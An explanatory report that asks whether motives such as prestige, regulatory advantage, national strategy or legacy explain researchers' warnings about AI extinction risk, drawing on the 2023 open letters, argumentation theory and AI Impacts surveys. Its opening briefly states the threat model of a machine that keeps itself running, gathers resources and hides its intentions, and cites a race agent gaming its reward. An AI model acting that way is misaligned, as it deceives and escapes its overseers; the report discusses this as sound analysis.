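# Non-financial motives as explanations for independent researchers' warnings about AI risk

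## What is the argument from independent agreement, and which motives could undercut it?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. Warnings about it predate today's chatbots. In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark wrote that the long-term impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all" (quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, 2025).

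Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, bases the worry on two premises. The first is that people can build, perhaps before long, a machine far better than humans at the kinds of thinking needed to take control of the world. The second is that such a machine may pursue other goals at human expense unless its builders align its goals with human values. Almost any goal would give the machine reason to keep itself running, gather resources and hide its intentions, because these help with nearly everything else. Brookings describes a harmless mismatch that has already occurred, in which an agent rewarded for points in a computer race went round in circles collecting them and ignored the finish. Häggström finds the case strong but concedes that nobody has literally proven the second premise.

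AI researchers disagree about how likely these risks are. An outsider who cannot judge the technical case will naturally ask who believes it and why.

### Effective altruism and the people outside it

Many of the researchers who work on AI risk came to it through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to direct their careers and donations to wherever they will do the most good. One offshoot, longtermism, gives great moral weight to the effects of present actions on distant generations. People who accept that view have a strong reason to make preventing human extinction one of their top priorities. Brownell (2023) reports in *Doom, Inc*, an investigation for the Canadian news outlet The Logic, that effective altruists have mostly shifted their attention from health in poor countries to AI safety.

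The movement also has money. Brownell traced much of it to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had given to both non-profits behind the 2023 public letters, had donated US$30 million to OpenAI, and was paying the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell that this abundant funding had probably influenced junior academics choosing a field.

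This is the main reason critics discount concern from the network. If a hundred people have read the same books and depend on the same donor, their agreement is little more evidence to an outsider than agreement among two or three of them. Other complaints concern the ideas themselves. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but finds gaps in both effective altruism and longtermism as guides to the social and political effects of AI. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that speculative scenarios draw attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. The label "effective altruism" has since become a political insult. In September 2026 the US Defense Department promised "Americanism, not effective altruism" in a graphic it posted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic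 leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026).

The usual reply points to people outside the movement. AISafety.info's *Experts are highly concerned*, an introductory text by a group that takes the risk seriously, first cites the heads of AI companies, then allows that readers should also hear from people with less of a conflict of interest. It names three academics "who are not selling anything":

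- Geoffrey Hinton, who holds a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023;
- Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who also holds a Turing Award and has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%;
- Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook.

The blogger Scott Alexander compiled an early list of this sort, which the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* summarises. He included only highly cited professors and respected industry scientists who had made several strong statements about AI risk.

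According to the argument from independent agreement, if the case for concern is sound, people who examine it separately should tend to accept it. If only a shared funder, community or employer sustains the concern, most people without those ties should not share it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell hold the concern and largely lack the ties, so the concern is more credible than it would be if only effective altruists held it. The argument does not require unanimity, and some leading AI scientists disagree. AISafety.info itself names Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng among those who dismiss the risk, and Richard Sutton, another pioneer of the field, told Brownell that he had read the main authors and "I do not see an argument".

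Independence is a matter of degree, however. Bengio told Brownell that he does not identify as an effective altruist, but he has described a book by Russell as a turning point in his own thinking, and Russell's research centre at Berkeley takes money from Open Philanthropy. Russell was already warning in public in 2014, two years before the centre opened, which weakens the link between the funding and Bengio's views. Reading a book is also an ordinary way to meet an argument, and the important question is whether Bengio then judged it for himself. Hinton has put the risk above 50% on his own judgement but quotes 10 to 20% because other people disagree, so his public figure is lower because it already takes their opinions into account.

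### The two letters of 2023

Most people learned of this agreement among experts through two public letters. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Tegmark is president of the institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. The signatories called on all AI laboratories "to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. Their concerns went well beyond extinction. They asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and automate away jobs, and whether people should risk losing control of civilisation. They also proposed measures for lawmakers, including new regulators, tracking of large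 computing resources, watermarks, audits and liability for harm. In the *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff added that they were not asking for a ban on AI research in general, and that their answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Bengio also signed. A student study put the total above 50,000 within two months, but the institute's own counter later showed 31,810.

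On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the much shorter *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single 22-word sentence reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It contains no policy proposals. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported more than 350 signatories that day.

The statement made news because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists three Turing Award winners (Hinton, Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman), the two people who wrote the standard AI textbook, professors from Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. Andrew Barto signed, although Sutton, his co-author on the standard textbook of reinforcement learning, wanted nothing to do with the campaign. The chief executives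 of the three best-known frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models, also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership did.

A list like that raises questions about motive because its signatories have different stakes in the same sentence. A retired professor has no product to sell. A chief executive may know more about the newest systems, but also stands to gain or lose from what lawmakers do next. The Center for AI Safety sorted the names by expertise, not by interest, into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", so Hassabis and Amodei appear under the same heading as Hinton, while Altman appears under the other. Goudarzi immediately asked why people with such fears would keep releasing and improving the technology. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’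 from new technology* (2023) reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected the campaign might be connected with the executives' calls for regulation. The newspaper noted that Facebook and other social media companies had earlier asked for rules and then taken part in the discussions where officials wrote them.

Several hundred signatures gathered partly through personal invitations that cited earlier names do not amount to several hundred separate conclusions. Brownell found that Tegmark emailed people who had signed the pause letter and asked them to sign the one-sentence statement, under the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Sutton said that Bengio had approached him about the pause letter. Petition organisers commonly do this, and it does not make any signature insincere.

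### Four motive explanations

A motive explanation is an explanation of why someone voices concern that would hold even if the arguments for the concern were bad. Critics of effective altruism usually raise grants as the motive, but grants can't explain warnings from people who take none. The explanations below cover the remaining motives, which this report calls "non-financial", meaning every motive other than philanthropic grants. A company's wish for favourable regulation counts as non-financial in this sense, even though it is about money, because it works through the market and the law and could move people whom no donor has ever paid.

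Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, is the best-known proponent of prestige and attention as an explanation for warnings about AI risk. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he describes people who begin with mild statements, grow more alarmist after receiving praise and attention, and then keep to that position because they want to stay consistent with their earlier words.

**Companies' interest in regulation and publicity.** Strict rules can give a large firm a regulatory moat, an advantage over rivals for whom compliance is relatively more expensive. Amir Hajian of the Toronto firm Arteria AI made this charge to Brownell, saying that safety rules would eliminate "everyone else who doesn't have big money, like us". If the large firms then shape the rules to suit themselves, the result is regulatory capture. The Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant made a related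 charge about advertising in March 2023, writing that for someone in Altman's position, talk of terrifying power "serves your marketing strategy".

**National strategy.** Warnings could serve one country's position against another's. *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, describes a faction that speaks of an AI arms race with China, some out of real concern for security and others for profit. In September 2026, after Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for a slower pace, the accusation came from both the US and China. President Trump called the fears a hoax and said that critics were playing into the hands of people who "could also be China". The Chinese state-backed newspaper Global Times wrote that Amodei's real aim was to curb China's AI development. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports both remarks.

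**Legacy.** Older scientists may want to shape how the world remembers their work, and warning that it could end civilisation presents it as important. No prominent writer has argued for this explanation at length. Schneier and Sanders come close when they write that Hinton and Bengio "appear deeply invested" in the idea that their creations have no limits, though they mention neither age nor reputation.

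### Belief, disclosure, volume and policy demand

People who offer these explanations often don't specify what the motive is supposed to explain. It might be what a person believes, whether they say it (disclosure), how loudly and how often they say it (volume), or which measures they ask for (policy demand). The letters of 2023 show how independently these can vary.

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. The sample is small and self-selected, and the work was not peer reviewed. Still, the answers make it harder to read a signature as a profession of faith. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause, and many did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears.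 Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Others wanted to give cautious companies cover or get regulators' attention. Ramón Brena, the retired researcher in Mexico who appears at the start of Brownell's investigation, signed the pause letter because he worried about jobs and personal data. He declined to sign the statement on extinction, which he did not think had a good scientific basis.

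People can also believe something and keep quiet. The Center for AI Safety introduced its statement by saying that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that it wanted to help people overcome this obstacle. Hinton said he left Google so that he could speak freely about his concerns. An observer can learn from his resignation when he became willing to speak, but much less about when or why he became concerned.

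In Ng's story, applause amplifies a mild worry that the person already has. The regulatory moat explanation applies most directly to policy demands, because an executive could sincerely fear catastrophe and still favour the version of a safety law that hurts competitors. The academics and the companies diverged early on policy. No executive of a major AI company backed the pause letter, whereas three chief executives signed a one-sentence statement containing no specific demands. Russell, presenting a paper by Hinton, Bengio and others in a University of Oxford release (2024), asked for strict government regulation rather than voluntary codes. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that in 2025 Hinton and Bengio went further and joined a call to ban the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that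 it can be done safely.

The argument from independent agreement depends on what researchers believe. A motive that only makes them speak more forcefully, or influences which laws they ask for, doesn't weaken it. A motive that produces the belief would weaken it seriously. A motive that affects only whether researchers share their views would also weaken it seriously, though less obviously. If praise encourages worried researchers to speak publicly while unworried ones see no reason to, the public record will show more agreement than exists, even though everyone in it is sincere.

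## When does a motive count as evidence against what someone says?

A speaker's motives count as evidence when listeners have to take the speaker's reasons on trust, but not when they can check those reasons themselves. People who argue about the warners' motives tend to miss this distinction, claiming either that motives have nothing to do with whether a speaker is right or that anyone who has found a motive can stop listening.

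### The genetic fallacy

Logicians use the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis mockingly named a common version of it "Bulverism", after an imaginary man called Ezekiel Bulver, who assumes that his opponent is wrong and then explains how the opponent came to be so foolish. Lewis gave the example of a man who believes that he has a large bank balance. His friends may suspect wishful thinking, but they can test that only by checking his sums. His wishes become relevant only if someone finds an error, which they may then help to explain. Lewis also pointed out that each side in a dispute can use Bulverism against the other.

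*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* applies the same reasoning to AI. The page is on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a book that argues for stopping the race to superintelligence. According to the page, chief executives may talk about danger to create hype or to look like the responsible ones, but neither motive bears on how very capable machines would behave, and the danger doesn't depend on whether talking about it makes or loses money.

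This is right about the danger, but it doesn't help an outsider decide whom to believe. The page itself goes on to cite a Nobel laureate, the most cited living scientist, "a steady trickle of whistleblowers" and hundreds of nervous researchers, and it stresses that many of the worried have no corporate incentive. Once someone offers witnesses as a reason for concern, the witnesses' motives become relevant. If Anyone Builds It partly concedes this by allowing that the profit motive reveals "a little about how much to trust the CEOs".

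### Arguments and testimony

Treating a motive as a refutation is a mistake. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, discusses a parent who smokes and tells her child that smoking is unhealthy. The child replies that the parent smokes too. The child can reasonably question the parent's sincerity, but would be wrong to dismiss her argument as worthless, because the medical evidence against smoking does not depend on her habits.

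Walton recommends asking anyone who attacks a speaker in this way whether the speaker's argument depends on her credibility, and whether the critic concludes that the claim is false or only that the speaker deserves less weight as a supporter of it. A witness in court asks the jury to rely on her honesty, so a lawyer may fairly attack her honesty in cross-examination. An *ad hominem*, or attack on the person, is not always a fallacy. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* adds that a critic who doubts a statement made on a person's say-so is not evading an argument, because none was given. According to the philosopher Heather Battaly, many recent writers accept that a speaker's character is sometimes relevant to whether others should believe her, even though it never affects whether her premises are true or her conclusion follows from them.

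Warnings about AI usually contain both arguments that readers can check and judgements that they have to take on trust. The claim that almost any goal would give a powerful machine a reason to keep itself running is an argument. Readers can look for flaws in it whoever makes it, so a hidden motive would not weaken it. Hinton has published no calculation that a reader could repeat for his estimate of 10 to 20%. Its credibility depends on his judgement and candour, so a hidden motive would seriously weaken it.

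An outsider who relies on the estimate is using what Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, calls argument from expert opinion. He considers it reasonable but defeasible, meaning that a listener may accept it provisionally but should give it up if certain problems emerge. *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) lists the questions Walton wants the listener to ask: how much the expert knows, whether the claim falls within the expert's field, what exactly the expert said, whether the expert is personally reliable, whether other experts agree, and what evidence supports the claim. A motive bears directly on personal reliability. It doesn't change what the expert knows, and it affects the question about other experts only if they have motives too.

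Walton borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock to show what happens when such a question gets an unfavourable answer. An object looks red, which gives an observer a reason to think it is red. The observer then learns that a red light is shining on it, and so loses that reason but gains no reason to think the object is another colour. Pollock called this kind of objection an undercutter, and used "rebutter" for an objection that shows a claim to be false. A motive for warning is an undercutter because it takes away a reason to believe the warning without showing that the warning is false.

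Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make an attack on a person seem effective even to listeners who recognise that it is irrelevant.

### Debunking arguments

Explaining concern about AI by a person's motives is an example of what philosophers call a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by pointing to its causes. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, breaks such arguments into two premises. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds a belief. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning that it does not tend to lead people to the truth. If both premises hold, the person's belief is unjustified. Flipping a coin to decide what to believe is a clear case. Kahane also counts self-interest and vanity as off-track influences, and gives the example of a doting mother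 who would admire anything her son did.

Even a successful debunking argument shows only that someone's belief is unjustified, and the belief may still be true. Such arguments can also apply to both sides of a dispute, since people who dismiss AI risk also have careers, employers and reputations.

Critics usually focus on the epistemic premise, which is easy to establish because nobody thinks that a wish for applause leads reliably to the truth about AI. The causal premise is much harder to establish, because Kahane requires the off-track process to explain the belief so completely that good reasons could have played no part in it. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that does not count against relativity. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* observes that people raised by flat-earthers would believe that the earth is flat, which is no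 reason for anyone else to doubt that it is round. Bengio's encounter with Russell's book likewise does not count against his warnings about AI risk.

Sometimes the cause of a belief is also a good reason for it. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) begins with White's belief that his friend Tom has a baby boy, which he holds because he remembers that the child is called Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. If a critic says that a scientist became worried only because of what the latest models could do, that explanation is of the same kind and doesn't harm the scientist's credibility.

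A person can also form a belief because of a motive and later hold it for good reasons. Kahane discusses the speculation that Karl Marx's theory of alienation grew out of a painful skin disease. Even if it did, the disease might have driven Marx to look for good reasons, and those reasons might have kept him convinced. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalisation, in which the motive also shapes the reasons the person finds. A scientist who first took up AI risk because it was fashionable could fit either description.

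Debunking most weakens arguments that appeal to agreement. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who says that if evolution would have given everyone an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that everyone has it is no reason to think it justified. Selection into a field can also weaken agreement as evidence, without changing anyone's mind. Most philosophers think that the "experience machine", an imaginary device that supplies any pleasant experience, refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Kahane reports Tim Mulgan's reply that many undergraduates find the example unconvincing, and that few of those undergraduates become philosophers. Agreement about AI risk could arise in the same way in a research field that mainly attracts people who are already worried.

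### A worked example

A little probability shows how much a motive should reduce the weight of a warning. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an outsider gives the arguments for concern a 5% chance of being good. An expert without a motive would speak out with probability 0.6 if the arguments were good and 0.1 if they were bad. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, is therefore 6. An expert with a motive is more likely to speak out in both cases, with probability 0.8 if the arguments are good and 0.4 if they are bad, so the ratio is only 2. The outsider should still become more confident on hearing this expert, but only from 5% to about 10%.

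To update, the outsider writes the 5% as odds of 1 to 19 and multiplies by the ratio. A warning from the expert without a motive gives odds of 6 to 19, or a probability of 24%. A warning from the expert with a motive gives 2 to 19, or just under 10%.

Now suppose that five experts speak, each with a motive. Their ratios multiply if they are independent given the truth, meaning that once the outsider knows whether the arguments are good, learning that one expert spoke doesn't change how likely another is to speak. Five ratios of 2 multiply to 32, which raises the 5% to about 63%. But if a single motive leads all five to speak or stay silent together, as it might if they had the same employer and the employer wanted signatures, the outsider learns no more from five warnings than from one. The ratio stays near 2, and the result is about 10%.

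| Experts who speak (invented numbers) | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the arguments are good, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One without a motive | 6 | 24% |
| One with a motive | 2 | 10% |
| Five, each with a separate motive | 32 | 63% |
| Five who share one motive | about 2 | 10% |
| Three who share one motive and two who share another | about 4 | 17% |

Agreement between people is much weaker evidence when they share one motive than when their motives differ. A critic might attribute a professor's warning to vanity, an executive's to a desire for market share and an official's to patriotism. All three explanations could be partly right and their agreement would still count for something. Pointing to a common funder is such an effective objection to agreement among effective altruists because it suggests one motive for all of them.

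The lesson assumes that each expert still responds to the arguments to some degree. If every expert's motive is so strong that the ratio falls to 1.2, five independent warnings have a combined ratio of only about 2.5, and the probability rises to about 12%. At a ratio of exactly 1, the experts would have spoken however strong or weak the arguments were, so even a thousand warnings would not change the probability.

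The outsider also has to count the people who stayed silent. In the example, an expert with a motive stays silent with probability 0.2 if the arguments are good and 0.6 if they are bad, a ratio of one third. If ten such experts could have spoken and only five did, the five warnings and five silences together give a ratio of about 0.13, and the 5% falls below 1%. The published list of signatories for an open letter doesn't show how many people read the letter and declined to sign.

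A motive to warn cannot by itself push the ratio below 1, because that would require an expert to be more likely to warn when the arguments are bad than when they are good. Jong and Visala discuss a similar case in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*. A critic who wants to show that religious beliefs are false, and not just unjustified, might propose a process that steers people towards falsehoods. None of the four motives described earlier works like that. For example, someone who wants attention would want it just as much if the danger were real.

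### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to lie, as when a stranger gives directions to the station. It is much less informative when the speaker would gain from being believed whether or not the message was true, because then honest and dishonest speakers say the same thing.

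A costly signal avoids this problem. It is an act that is credible because someone who did not mean it would lose too much by doing it. An example is a used-car dealer's offer of a three-year warranty. If the cars are sound, the dealer expects few repair bills, but if they are poor, the warranty could ruin the business. The size of the cost matters less than the difference between what an honest dealer and a dishonest one would pay, so a large licence fee that every dealer pays is no evidence of the quality of anyone's cars.

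Signing a public letter is usually close to cheap talk. Giving up a well-paid job to speak freely is closer to a costly signal, because a person may find the sacrifice worthwhile if they think the danger is real but will probably keep the salary if they don't. Suppose the expert with a motive would lose a job by warning, and that this lowers the probability of speaking from 0.8 to 0.3 if the arguments are good and from 0.4 to 0.03 if they are bad. Far fewer experts would speak, but the likelihood ratio for each warning would rise from 2 to 10.

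The relevant sacrifice is what a person loses minus what they gain. A researcher who resigns loses a salary but may gain newspaper interviews, a book contract or investors for a new company. An observer who ignores those gains will overestimate the sacrifice.

### Five tests for a motive

The example and the theory of signals suggest five questions to ask about any proposed motive.

A reward is a poor explanation for a concern that came before it, unless the person saw the reward coming. *If Anyone Builds It* says that its authors told Altman and Musk that starting OpenAI was a foolish idea before the two men co-founded it. It also quotes Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That weakens the idea that he invented the fear to sell OpenAI's later products, though he co-founded the company in the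 same year and may already have had it in mind. Concern that begins late is harder to interpret. A scientist who first spoke out in 2023 might have been responding to journalists' much greater interest in AI risk after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, or to new evidence of what the systems could do.

If people warn about AI risk because they are rewarded for it, we should expect them to warn when they benefit and stop when they don't, so it matters whether the speaker lost anything by warning.

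Anonymous surveys can help test whether researchers express concern about AI risk to gain recognition, because an unsigned answer earns them none. If researchers are just as worried in anonymous surveys as in public, a desire for recognition cannot explain much of their concern. The test is less useful when a motive has already changed what someone believes, because that person will sincerely report the changed belief.

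When a speaker asks for a policy that would hurt their own interests, the request is strong evidence that they mean what they say. The evidence is ambiguous if the policy would help them. For example, a company with an excellent security team might ask for compulsory security audits because it fears theft, because its rivals would struggle to pass them, or for both reasons.

The last test is to compare people. If many people with the same motive hold the opposite view, the motive does not explain much. It also helps to look for people who hold the view without the motive. *A Non-Cynical Reading of AI Risk Letters*, an essay published in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge after the one-sentence statement of May 2023, asks why academics signed the letters if everything was about business.

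The four motives make different predictions on these tests.

| Test | Prestige and attention | Companies' interest in regulation and publicity | National strategy | Legacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Concern grows after the press takes an interest | Warnings begin once a company has products or a lead to protect | Warnings increase as a rival country catches up | Concern begins near the end of a career or after major honours |
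| Cost | People warn where it wins approval and stop where it brings ridicule | Executives warn but do not accept lost sales or delays | Nobody accepts limits on their own country | Scientists wait until they have little left to lose |
| Anonymity | Concern is much lower in anonymous answers | Staff are less worried in private than their company is in public | Experts from rival countries disagree less in private than in public | Older scientists are no more worried than others in anonymous answers |
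| Policy direction | No clear prediction | Companies ask for rules that burden smaller rivals most | Experts ask for limits on the rival and freedom at home | No clear prediction |
| Comparison | Others who could win attention by warning also warn | Companies in a similar position also warn | Experts in the rival country reject the warnings | Pioneers of similar age and standing also warn |

If the arguments, rather than some other motive, led researchers to warn about AI risk, we would expect concern to appear in anonymous answers and in more than one country. We would also expect some researchers to accept real losses and some to ask for rules that would bind them.

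A critic has to name the motive before looking at the evidence. Otherwise some motive will fit whatever a researcher does, and the explanation predicts nothing. For example, a critic could say that a researcher who stays at a company is protecting its market, that one who leaves wants fame, that a young one is building a career, and that an old one is thinking of posterity.

### Limits of the tests

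The tests can show that people mean what they say, but sincere people are often wrong. People have died for incompatible religions, for example, so some of them must have died for false beliefs. The Algorithmic Bridge essay rejects the cynical view of the AI risk letters but does not find the warners' sincerity reassuring. It says the most committed warners are honest people with a "quasi-religious conviction" resting on logic that is superficial but hard to debunk. The essay acknowledges that it may have put this too firmly and that many signatories do not fit the description. If it is right about the others, they would pass most of the tests, because they would have worried early, would make sacrifices, and would give the same answers anonymously.

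Having a motive is also different from being biased, which means no longer being open to contrary evidence. A person with a lot at stake may still change their mind when the evidence changes, and stubbornness can keep someone from doing so even when they have nothing to gain. Outsiders can usually see a person's stake more easily than their state of mind, so they may be tempted to treat the stake as proof of bias.

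Someone can have a motive for making a claim and also a good reason to make it. A locksmith who says that a customer's front door is easy to force wants to sell a new lock. But the existing lock may in fact be bad, and the locksmith may know this better than the customer does. A sensible customer asks him to show how the door can be forced, rather than taking his word for it or assuming that he is lying.

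## Which researchers are worried when their answers are anonymous?

The best evidence of what AI researchers think when they get no public credit for their answers comes from four surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The surveys, conducted in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues mostly the same questions. In every round, the median respondent gave advanced AI at least a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad.

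### The survey of October 2023

The largest round took place in October 2023, five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) looked up everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five major conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses (15%). They offered each respondent $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a survey that took a median of about 16 minutes.

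The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and promised anonymised results. This protected respondents from the public more than from the organisers, who sent each person a private link. Many respondents later let the organisers thank them by name. The list of names includes Bengio, but it doesn't show what anyone answered.

Two parts of the survey covered human extinction. In one, a general question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. At least 5% was the answer of 57.8% of respondents, and 38% gave it at least 10%. About 68% thought good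 outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave at least 5% to the worst outcome.

Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random. All three asked for the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
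| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

The middle row contains a logical problem. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such a disaster, so it cannot be more probable than all of those ways together. Yet the people who saw the narrower question gave the higher median. They may have found a specific story easier to imagine than an abstract one. No individual contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version, but the difference shows that whether the typical answer is 5% or 10% deserves little weight. The more consistent result is that most respondents gave at least 5% under every wording.

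Wording can matter far more than this. In an earlier study that Grace and colleagues mention, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put. The graduates who gave the tiny numbers had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace replies that a researcher who meant a minute probability would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%. She adds that researchers who have thought more about the subject, and have presumably come across other rare events, don't give lower numbers. It is therefore unlikely that most respondents meant a minute probability, but they may not have calculated 5% either. Many probably chose it as a round number for "unlikely, but worth worrying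 about".

### Employer, region, thought and seniority

The median answer to the extinction questions was 5% in both academia and industry, so the results for industry researchers as a whole do not support the idea that companies manufacture the concern. However, industry here includes any company whose staff publish research, and most of those companies do not build frontier systems.

Region made a modest difference. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who took it in North America or Europe. The groups are based on where people studied, not where they live or which government they favour, and Asia includes India, Japan and South Korea as well as China. Even so, the higher figure among researchers educated in Asia makes it hard to see the concern as a purely American position.

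Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought "little" or "very little". Grace and colleagues point out that people may think a lot about a subject because it already worries them, so the difference doesn't necessarily show that the case for concern grows stronger on inspection.

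None of these differences appeared in the general question about long-run outcomes. The median estimate for "extremely bad" was 5% in both industry and academia, in both Asia and North America, and among both people who had thought more about the topic and people who had thought less.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the project's own account of the same survey, compares respondents by seniority, using the share who gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

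| Respondents | Share giving at least 5% to "extremely bad" |
|---|---|
| All | 57.8% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| 5 or more years in the field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in the field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in the field | 48.0% |

Highly cited researchers gave much the same answers as the rest. Those with long experience were less worried, though nearly half of the people with at least 20 years in the field still gave 5% or more. The group with at least five years' experience includes everyone with 20, so newcomers must have been more worried than average. The survey does not show why. Older researchers have seen earlier predictions about AI fail, which could make them sceptical of new ones. They may also work in different branches of the field, or younger people may have entered it because they already expected machines to become very powerful. Concern doesn't rise with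 age, so Hinton and the other elderly scientists who warn in public are somewhat unusual among their contemporaries.

### Before and after the publicity

The previous survey took place fourteen months earlier, in 2022, before ChatGPT and both of the famous letters came out and while Hinton still worked at Google. If publicity had created the concern, the 2023 answers should have shown noticeably more of it.

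On the question about AI advances in general, the median answer was 5% in both years, while the mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. On the question about loss of control, the median stayed at 10% and the mean fell from 20.5% to 19.4%. Answers about long-run outcomes became less pessimistic. The mean probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving them at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

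In 2022, researchers' combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. A year later, that date was 2047. Researchers had evidently noticed the progress of the new systems and expected powerful AI sooner, but they did not think it was any more likely to end in disaster.

The 2022 sample was much smaller, with 738 respondents from two conferences, and only about 150 people answered each extinction question. Changes of a point or two therefore mean little. In 2023, respondents from those two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's, so the wider sample is unlikely to have hidden a large rise.

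AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, summarising it under the headline *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio.hu, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses for authors who had published at the same six venues in 2023, received 2,052 responses (10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

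The median answer to the question about AI advances in general had doubled, from 5% to 10%, while the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When the organisers combined the three versions of the extinction question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The safest reading of the doubling is that concern rose modestly. People usually answer questions like this in round numbers, so few give 7% or 8%, and the median tends to land on either 5% or 10%. It moves from 5% to 10% when the share of people giving at least 10% passes half. In 2023 that share was between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording, so a small shift in opinion was enough to double the median. The lower response rate and the removal of some respondents may also have contributed.

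Hinton publicly quotes a risk of 10 to 20%, and Bengio has said 20%. Both estimates are at or above the median of the anonymous answers, but about a quarter of respondents gave a higher number than either. Hundreds of other researchers therefore share their view without having an audience for it. That doesn't show why Hinton or Bengio speaks, because an anonymous survey can't confirm what a particular researcher privately thinks.

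### Staff at the frontier companies

The surveys provide the least evidence about industry researchers, the group whose motives critics suspect most. AI Impacts finds respondents through papers published at particular venues, where frontier companies now publish less of their research. According to Portfolio.hu, the organisers think staff from these companies were probably under-represented in 2024. In 2023, industry researchers were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited.

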